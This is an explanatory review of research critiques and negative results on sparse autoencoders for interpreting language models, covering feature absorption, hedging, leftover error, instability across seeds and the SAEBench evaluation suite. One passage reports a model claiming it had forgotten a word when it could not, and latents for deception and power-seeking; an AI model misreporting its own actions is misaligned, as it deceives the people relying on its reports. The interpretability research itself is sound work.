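# Critiques and negative results for sparse autoencoders, 2024–2025

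## What a sparse autoencoder is and what was hoped of it by mid-2024

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those numbers into parts people can interpret. From late 2023, SAEs were the most popular method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its inner components. Between September 2024 and March 2025, several papers reported that the parts miss cases they should cover and often perform worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

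### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Most of these neurons are hard to interpret by looking at which text makes them respond, because they respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations.

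The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed this in tiny networks that had to represent five made-up features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

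A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with n, so a model can represent more features than it has dimensions. These features interfere with each other, because one active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. Rare features seldom interfere because they are seldom active together, and a threshold can filter out the small false readings. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) cites the classical bound that if at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons can hold all m, provided the features may be read back nonlinearly. The paper treats reading them back linearly as a separate requirement.

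A neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition, though. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, points out that this also happens when feature directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe another cause, using an example with one on/off neuron and four equally common features, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that responds to two features. This persuaded them to stop trying to build language models whose neurons each respond to a single feature, and instead to decompose ordinary models after training.

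### From activation to latents and back

If an activation is a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list, one can search for a list that makes such short sums possible. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, note that this is sparse dictionary learning, a problem that dates from the 1990s. An SAE is a cheap approximate way of solving it. It takes an activation x and first computes

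$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

This is the encoder. The vector f has one entry for each latent, a latent being one unit of the SAE's dictionary, and the function σ sets most entries to zero. The number of latents is the SAE's width, and it is normally much larger than the length of x. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Each column of W_dec is the direction belonging to one latent, so the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the latents that fired, plus a constant. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts all the weights to make the average of

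$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

as small as possible, where S(f) is a penalty for using many latents and λ sets how much that penalty counts. The average number of latents that fire per token is the L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. In an L1 SAE, σ is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, and S(f) is the sum of the latents' values. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Its S(f) is the number of active latents.

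For example, suppose activations have two numbers and the SAE has three latents, with biases of zero and directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for Arabic script, (−0.5, 0.87) for DNA sequences, and (−0.5, −0.87) for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The encoder and decoder both use these directions. An Arabic token has the activation (2, 0). Multiplying it by each direction gives 2, −1 and −1, the ReLU leaves (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0). If a token carries both Arabic and DNA at strength 2, its activation is (1, 1.73), the encoder gives (1, 1, 0), and the decoder returns (0.5, 0.87). The correct two latents fire, but at half the strength they should, so the scheme works only if such overlaps are rare.

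The same example shows a defect of the L1 penalty. With λ = 0.1, the exact answer for the Arabic token, 2, gives an error term of 0 and a sparsity term of 0.2, for a total loss of 0.2. If the encoder outputs 1.95 instead, the error term is 0.0025 and the sparsity term is 0.195, for a slightly lower total of 0.1975. L1 training therefore pushes every active latent below its proper value, which is called shrinkage, while TopK and JumpReLU avoid that pressure.

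The encoder is deliberately weak. Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team criticized this weakness in its first progress update of 2024, describing the encoder, a linear map followed by a ReLU, as a weak function with a range of issues.

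The loss does not refer to concepts. A person or a language model assigns a label such as "Arabic script" afterwards, by looking at the text on which a latent fires. A feature is a concept that the model itself is supposed to represent, and a latent may or may not match one. Anthropic's papers used the word "feature" for both, which made it easy to assume that they matched. The definition of a feature was also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

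### How researchers scored an SAE

Researchers had no list of true features to compare against, so they used proxies. The most common was reconstruction quality at a given L0. One way to measure it is the share of the variation in x that x̂ accounts for. Another is to replace x with x̂ in the language model and see how much worse the model predicts text. This second measure, called loss recovered, runs from 0% (as bad as deleting the layer's output) to 100% (no harm). Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Their main SAE, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79%, and their largest, with 131,072, recovered 94.5%.

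The other score was interpretability. One author rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0 and the median latent 12. Automated ratings covered more latents. A language model read samples of text on which a latent fired, wrote an explanation, and then used only that explanation to predict where the latent would fire in new text. Latents again scored much higher than neurons. DeepMind's team found such ratings useful, but warned that they might carry systematic biases.

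Both kinds of rating start from text on which the latent fires, so they mostly measure specificity (whether the concept is present when the latent is active). They measure sensitivity (whether the latent is active when the concept is present) much less well. Bricken and colleagues did check sensitivity for a few latents. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of their tokens but 81% of those on which their Arabic latent fired. However, that latent did not fire on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", and a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. They interpreted this as the latents covering Arabic script between them. When Anthropic moved to a larger model, its researchers conceded that they had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity at scale, which turned out to be a serious gap.

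An older technique, linear probing, does measure sensitivity. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one concept. Researchers collect activations from text with and without the concept, then fit weights w and a bias b so that w·x + b is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. Garg and colleagues trace the idea to Alain and Bengio, who showed in 2016 that such classifiers could pick out cats or dogs increasingly well in the deeper layers of vision models. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses at most k inputs, which can be neurons or SAE latents. With k = 1, it tests whether a single latent already tracks the concept, including whether the latent fails to fire when the concept is present.

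### The hope of a complete list

Larger SAEs added latents for new subjects, but they also replaced some general latents with several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in an SAE with 512 latents, three in an SAE with 4,096, and many more in one with 16,384. Of the three, one was mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

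They interpreted this splitting optimistically, conjecturing that an SAE of unlimited width would return some ideal set of "true features" and that smaller SAEs return blurred summaries of the same set. The choice of width would then matter little, because any width would show the same features at some resolution. They found some support for this when they trained two copies of their one-layer model from different random starts and fitted an SAE to each. The typical latent in one had a close counterpart in the other, with a median correlation of 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. But they also noted that some features may be continuous surfaces rather than single directions. In that case, no finite list would describe them uniquely, and splitting could go on without end.

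The next doubt was whether these results would hold outside a toy model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Fewer than 300 latents fired on a typical token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers set that latent to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another latent fired on bugs in several programming languages, and forcing it on made the model predict an error message for correct code.

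The list was incomplete. A latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. But the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all. About 65% of the largest SAE's latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE tends to have a latent for a concept only if the concept is common enough in the training text. By their estimate, capturing something mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working latents. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, and that finding them all with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the language model had.

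For safety, the main hope was a full list of a model's features. Templeton and colleagues wrote of interpretability as a possible "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in use. They found latents for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but cautioned that a model can represent lying without lying. In one trial they asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer, and when they increased its activation, the model's reply included the word and stated that it could not forget. They had not been looking for that latent, and it illustrates their main argument for SAEs over linear probes, which was that one training run yields millions of directions, including ones that no researcher would have thought to label.

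Templeton and colleagues also ran a small comparison between latents and probes. They built each probe from the same few examples that had led them to a latent, subtracting one group's activations from the other's. They could interpret none of the resulting directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. This was a hard test for probes, which are normally built from far more examples, and they left open whether the latents' advantage would be compelling in practice.

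In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (August 2024), Lewis Smith, a member of DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, separated two claims that people often ran together. The weak claim is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions in its activation space, and Smith thought the evidence for it was good. The strong claim is that all or nearly all of them are. Only the strong claim, together with the assumption that each direction has a meaning people can grasp on its own, would make a large enough catalogue of features a complete description of the model. Smith saw that assumption behind the proposal to list every feature and check each for safety, which he traced to Elhage and colleagues among others.

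The missing London boroughs imply undiscovered features only if everything a model can recall must have its own direction. Templeton and colleagues themselves noted that "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together pick out New York City without a latent for it. An SAE can also learn more latents than it needs to describe the model. In Smith's example, a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, so six directions describe it fully, yet a wide SAE may learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape. The larger set is a worse description of the model. Some knowledge may also have no direction at all. A chess program can prefer a move because of a deep search through possible games, without any single place inside it that represents the reason.

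If only the weak claim held, an SAE could still reveal an example of something worrying inside a model, but it could not show that nothing worrying was there. Smith kept working with SAEs and later judged the general argument correct.

The essay contained no experiments, and outsiders could not run their own on Claude 3 Sonnet because its weights are private. They could, however, experiment on Google DeepMind's open Gemma 2 language models. On 31 July 2024 the company had released Gemma Scope, a free collection of hundreds of JumpReLU SAEs for these models. Many later critics worked on these SAEs.

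## Autumn 2024: latents that fail to fire and error that larger SAEs do not remove

To test whether a latent fires every time its concept is present, researchers need a concept whose presence they can always verify. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used the first letter of a word. Gemma 2 2B, one of the models that Gemma Scope covers, receives many words as single tokens rather than strings of letters, but it can usually name a token's first letter. The researchers gave it prompts that contained examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and ended with a word whose letter was missing. They recorded the activation at that last word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the words, then used the other 20% to compare the probe with the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

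No SAE matched the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, the latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. With a high L0, they caught more words but produced more false positives. An intermediate L0 gave the best balance on average, but the best value varied by letter.

### The word "short"

In one SAE for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81 out of 1. It fires on most such words but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires there instead.

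Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses that contribution. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the model's score for the right letter fell relative to the average score of the wrong letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent lowered it by well under 0.5. They then removed the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test. Zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been using the S direction inside it to identify the first letter of "short".

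They used the term "feature absorption" for cases like this, where a general latent fails to fire because a more specific latent has taken over its direction. The Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues studied had a similar gap. Knowing that some other latent fires instead hardly helps someone who wants to use a latent as a detector, because anyone reading the text on which latent 1085 fires would label it "short" and have no reason to count it among the latents for S.

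### Why training favours absorption

Call the direction for "starts with S" f₁ and the direction for "short" f₂, and suppose that they are perpendicular and of length one. The child f₂ never appears without its parent f₁. The activation is therefore f₁ for other S words, f₁ + f₂ for "short", and zero for everything else. Chanin and colleagues considered SAEs with two latents, a ReLU and the following weights, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

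| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Latent 2 | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

On other S words, latent 1 has the value 1 and latent 2 the value 0, so the decoder returns f₁. On "short", latent 1 has the value (f₁ − δf₂)·(f₁ + f₂) = 1 − δ and latent 2 has the value 1. The decoder returns

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect whatever δ is, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes these solutions. Let p₁₁ be the share of tokens with both features and p₁₀ the share with the parent alone. The average L1 cost is

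$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

which falls as δ rises. In the toy model that Chanin and colleagues trained, the parent was present 25% of the time and the child 5%, so p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20. The cost is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. At δ = 1, latent 1 means "starts with S, unless the word is short".

The proof compares only members of this family of weights, so it does not rule out better weights outside the family or show that training will end up at this solution. It also puts no limit on the length of the decoder columns, which matters because doubling a column and halving its latent's value leaves the reconstruction unchanged while halving that latent's L1 penalty. Requiring every column to have length one fixes this. Latent 2 then has to fire at √2 instead of 1 under full absorption, and the penalty becomes 0.27, still below 0.30.

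Chanin and colleagues tested whether SAEs reach this solution by training one with four latents on 100 million artificial activations, built from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent added the parent's direction to its own. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features.

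Absorption also occurred without perfect co-occurrence or an L1 penalty. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1, which the researchers called partial absorption. They also found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, a kind of TopK SAE that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens and has no sparsity penalty. Because the number of active latents is limited, absorption lets another latent fire instead, which can reduce the error.

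### How often latents absorb one another

To count cases of absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first had to set aside ordinary feature splitting, where several latents together cover one letter. One SAE, for example, had separate latents for capital and lower-case L. They therefore used k-sparse probes to build a set of latents for each letter, adding latents as long as each one raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then looked for words that the linear probe classified correctly but on which no latent in the set fired. They counted such a word as absorbed if removing one particular latent hurt the model's answer much more than removing any other, and if that latent pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

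The absorption rate rose with width and sparsity. The extra latents in a wider SAE also made the general ones less reliable, which complicated the hope that wider SAEs would find more features and approach a complete list. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number they had trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

The metric probably undercounts absorption. It misses words for which several latents share the absorbed direction, as well as partial absorption, because it requires the main latents to be completely silent. It also cannot be used after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so removing a latent at the original word changes little. All these measurements concern spelling. The argument applies to any concept with more specific concepts beneath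 it, which would include deception, but the paper did not measure absorption there.

### Matryoshka SAEs and feature hedging

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective so that absorption would no longer pay. They named their design after Russian nesting dolls. Its largest version had 65,536 latents, and during training the first 2,048 had to rebuild the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through five levels. The loss adds up the errors at all levels:

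$$\sum_{m}\|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

The S example shows why this works. Suppose latent 1 belongs to the inner level and latent 2 only to the outer one. Under full absorption, latent 1 is silent on "short", so the inner level outputs zero and its squared error is 2. Without absorption, the inner level outputs f₁ and the error is 1. Since "short" makes up 5% of tokens, absorption adds 0.05 to the average loss. If there were an L1 penalty, absorption would reduce it by only 0.05λ at each level, and λ was 0.00003 in the toy model of Chanin and colleagues.

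On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed an average of one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. It explained slightly less of the variance (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues also looked beyond spelling, in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both the general latent and the one for Lily. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that such failures came from short-sighted training objectives and were not fundamental to SAEs.

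Two months later, *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reported a drawback of Matryoshka SAEs. Their inner levels are in effect very narrow SAEs, and a narrow SAE can mix a child feature into its parent's latent. If an SAE has only one latent for the same two features at the same rates, and that latent returns exactly f₁ whenever the parent is present, it misses f₂ on 5% of tokens, for an average error of 0.05. If it returns f₁ + 0.2f₂ instead, it is slightly wrong on every S word, but the average error falls to 0.04. A one-latent SAE trained at these rates learned a direction with about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because mixing in the child does not make the latent fire more often.

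They called this feature hedging. The reconstruction term of the loss causes it, whereas the pressure for sparsity causes absorption. Hedging requires only that features be correlated, and it gets worse as an SAE gets narrower, so making an SAE smaller to avoid absorption increases hedging.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had represented parts of the missing features, their decoder directions should shift as the new latents begin to represent those parts instead. They counted only movement along the new latents' directions beyond what they would expect for random directions. The shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not reach zero even at 65,536. Separately, they added a single latent, which came to fire on style sheets in web pages. The old latent that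 changed most was one for "rel", the HTML attribute used to link style sheets.

Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder direction and absorption subtracts some, so the two can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues tried giving the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka SAE on several measures. They also showed that a single weight per level cannot always balance every pair of features. *HiPACE* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for how Matryoshka training changes the point at which absorption becomes advantageous, but it assumes that the innermost latent aligns with the parent, and hedging disturbs that alignment.

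### Dark matter

In the derivation above, absorption leaves the reconstruction perfect, so low reconstruction error is not evidence against absorption. A separate question was whether the error would disappear if SAEs became large enough.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, had trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. They measured the squared error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. It fell smoothly as they spent more computing power, but the curve fitted much better if they let it level off above zero. In the version they published in 2025, Gao and colleagues gave the fit as

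$$L = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where C is the computing power spent on the SAE as a fraction of what it took to train GPT-4. At C = 0.00001 the formula gives an error of 0.24. At C = 1, far outside the range they tested, it gives 0.15, and no amount of computing power would bring it below 0.09. They had not been sure that there should be a floor at all. One possibility they raised was that activations contain something other than sparse features, such as unstructured noise.

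Substituting the largest SAE's reconstructions for GPT-4's activations gave a loss recovered of 98.2%. But with the remaining error, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this leftover error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. If a model has a feature for which the SAE has no latent, then whenever that feature is active, its direction is present in both the activation and the error. A linear map from the activation to the error can learn to copy that direction, so missing features should show up in the part of the error that such a map can predict. The rest, which they called nonlinear error, needs another explanation.

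They fitted these maps on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They measured accuracy by R², the share of variance a prediction explains. A linear probe predicted the squared length of the error with an R² of 70% to 95%, so the size of an SAE's error on an activation is largely predictable from the activation itself. Predictions of the error vector had an R² of 15% to 72%. Larger SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

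As SAEs grew wider, the linear part of the error shrank. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant for a given L0 in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined most closely (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B). If it also stayed constant in SAEs wider than any yet trained, increasing width alone would not remove it. But in the four other layers where they compared widths, the nonlinear part shrank somewhat as width increased, though they had too few SAEs there to be sure of the trend. It also shrank when more latents were allowed to fire.

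To test whether linear and nonlinear error differed, they took one SAE in which the two were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 0.59 of the variance unexplained, against 0.54 for the one trained on linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These modest differences suggest that nonlinear error contains fewer features that the original SAE has no latent for, but an SAE could still explain about two fifths of it. Both kinds of error damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

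Engels and colleagues tested whether the SAE's weak encoder caused the error. They kept the decoder's directions but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents to use on each token. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Predicting the error from SAEs on the model components that feed into the layer worked better, accounting for 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part.

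They tentatively suggested that the SAE itself causes much of the nonlinear error by learning slightly wrong directions and assigning them slightly wrong strengths. To test this, they used an SAE's output as artificial activations, whose features they knew, and added random noise to the reconstructions. Their estimate of nonlinear error had a correlation of 0.90 with the amount of added noise. A similar test did not work on activations built from random directions, so the method depends on how features are arranged. If the explanation is right, the nonlinear error reflects flaws in the SAE more than undiscovered structure in the language model.

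Some apparent faults in SAEs do come from the model, though. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. When they removed these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned far fewer dense latents. This suggests that dense latents are not mere artefacts of training, although the researchers could explain fewer than half of them.

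## Winter 2024–25: no fixed set of features, and a benchmark that looks beyond reconstruction

A better SAE might avoid absorption and leftover error. Over the winter of 2024–25, researchers asked the more basic question of whether SAEs converge on one correct list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) called a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units can be broken down further). Bricken and colleagues had in effect conjectured that a wide enough SAE would find such a set.

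### Moving latents between SAEs

An SAE's output is a sum with one term per latent, so researchers can move a latent from one SAE to another by adding its term. Leask and colleagues called this stitching. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one can lower or raise the reconstruction error. Leask and colleagues called a latent that lowers the error a novel latent, because it supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. The error rises when the smaller SAE already had the information, which is then represented twice, and they called this kind a reconstruction latent.

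Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted latents by decoder direction. A latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 (0.4 for Gemma Scope). They chose these thresholds by looking at how similarity related to the change in error, so the boundary is approximate.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smallest SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher when this latent fired than when it didn't, compared with only 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. Adding all 657 latents to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%, about half of the gap between the two SAEs. The smallest SAE's set of features was therefore incomplete,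 and some of its error came from information it had missed.

Taken alone, that is a reason to train larger SAEs, but a larger SAE also learns different latents for information the smaller one already captured. When Leask and colleagues replaced groups of latents in a smaller SAE with the matching reconstruction latents from a larger one, L0 almost always fell, so the larger SAE was representing similar information with fewer active latents. Some of these reconstruction latents were the familiar result of feature splitting. Others resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as if the larger SAE had merged them.

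### Why sparsity favours combinations

Leask and colleagues explained the merging with Smith's example of three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two to describe a blue square, while an SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one.

Both SAEs can rebuild the activation perfectly. Suppose the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, each is present at strength 1, and all decoder columns have length one. The six-latent SAE has an L0 of 2 and an L1 penalty of 2λ. The nine-latent SAE has an L0 of 1, and its single active latent fires at √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combinations once the SAE is wide enough to hold them, even if colour and shape vary independently. Someone looking for "blue" in the wider SAE would have to find three latents and notice what they have in common.

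To test whether real latents were combinations like these, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a language model's activations. The meta-SAE was a BatchTopK SAE with 2,304 "meta-latents", trained to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE from about four meta-latents on average.

The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations behind these labels. To check them, the researchers gave it the explanations of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked which of five latents they described. It picked the right one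 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The meta-latents also pointed in much the same directions as the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with those of the ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that many latents in a large SAE are partly made up of concepts that a small SAE represents separately.

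The size of that part is less clear. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest might be information specific to Einstein that no mixture of general concepts supplies, or error in the meta-SAE. The meta-latents may not be atomic either, since the same pressure for sparsity shaped them.

Leask and colleagues concluded that no single SAE width gives a unique and complete list of atomic features. They were unsure whether canonical units exist, and acknowledged that they had studied only two language models and no SAEs as large as Anthropic's. They advised trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. In their tests with one-latent probes, the effect of width on accuracy varied by dataset.

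### Same data, different latents

When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents in one had a close counterpart in the other. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reported much less agreement. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

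Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired them up using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of the small open model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

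The share of latents without a counterpart in another SAE fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend much better than one that falls to zero, so some latents may have no counterpart however many SAEs are trained.

Latents with a partner had better explanations on average, but many without one were easy to interpret. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that explanation, a language model could tell with 86.5% accuracy whether the latent would fire on a piece of text. The closest available partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words, so a researcher who had trained only that SAE would have had no reason to suspect that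 the first latent existed.

TopK SAEs agreed less across seeds than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. They also agreed less than Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. The 94% figure came from ReLU SAEs, most of them smaller, which probably explains much of the difference. Agreement also fell as SAEs became wider, the opposite of what Bricken and colleagues' conjecture suggests.

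Absorption does not seem to be the main cause of disagreement between seeds. Agreement fell when more latents were allowed to fire, which reduces absorption, and rose with longer training, which increases absorption. Paulo and Belrose instead blamed the shape of the loss function, which has many local minima where training can settle. In the 2026 version of their paper, they added that the TopK function is discontinuous, which may make the problem worse. They also learned from DeepMind's team that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, so agreement among those SAEs could make them look more stable than they are.

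Later work suggests that the latents that differ between training runs matter less than their number implies. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. Stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

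The unstable directions also tended to lie in the same lower-dimensional regions across runs, which two SAEs can divide into different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled distinct latents from several seeds to build more stable SAEs that explained as much variance as before. This is reassuring for people who want good reconstructions, but less so for those who want a catalogue of features in which each direction is supposed to have its own meaning.

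### Eight ways to score an SAE

If neither width nor seed leads to one correct list, researchers need another way to decide which SAE is better. Most work on new designs had aimed for lower reconstruction error at a given L0. Taken to its extreme, that goal rewards an SAE of unlimited width that fires a single latent for each activation, which could reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, proposed a broader set of tests. They had released a trial version in December 2024, and the paper followed in March 2025 with eight measures:

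| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a written explanation of a latent to predict where it fires |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can detect a labelled concept such as a profession or a programming language |
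| Feature absorption | How much of a first-letter concept other latents have taken over from the main ones |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave related facts alone, for example by placing Paris in Japan while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biological knowledge without harming answers on other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an unwanted clue |
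| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one category harms the detection of that category alone |

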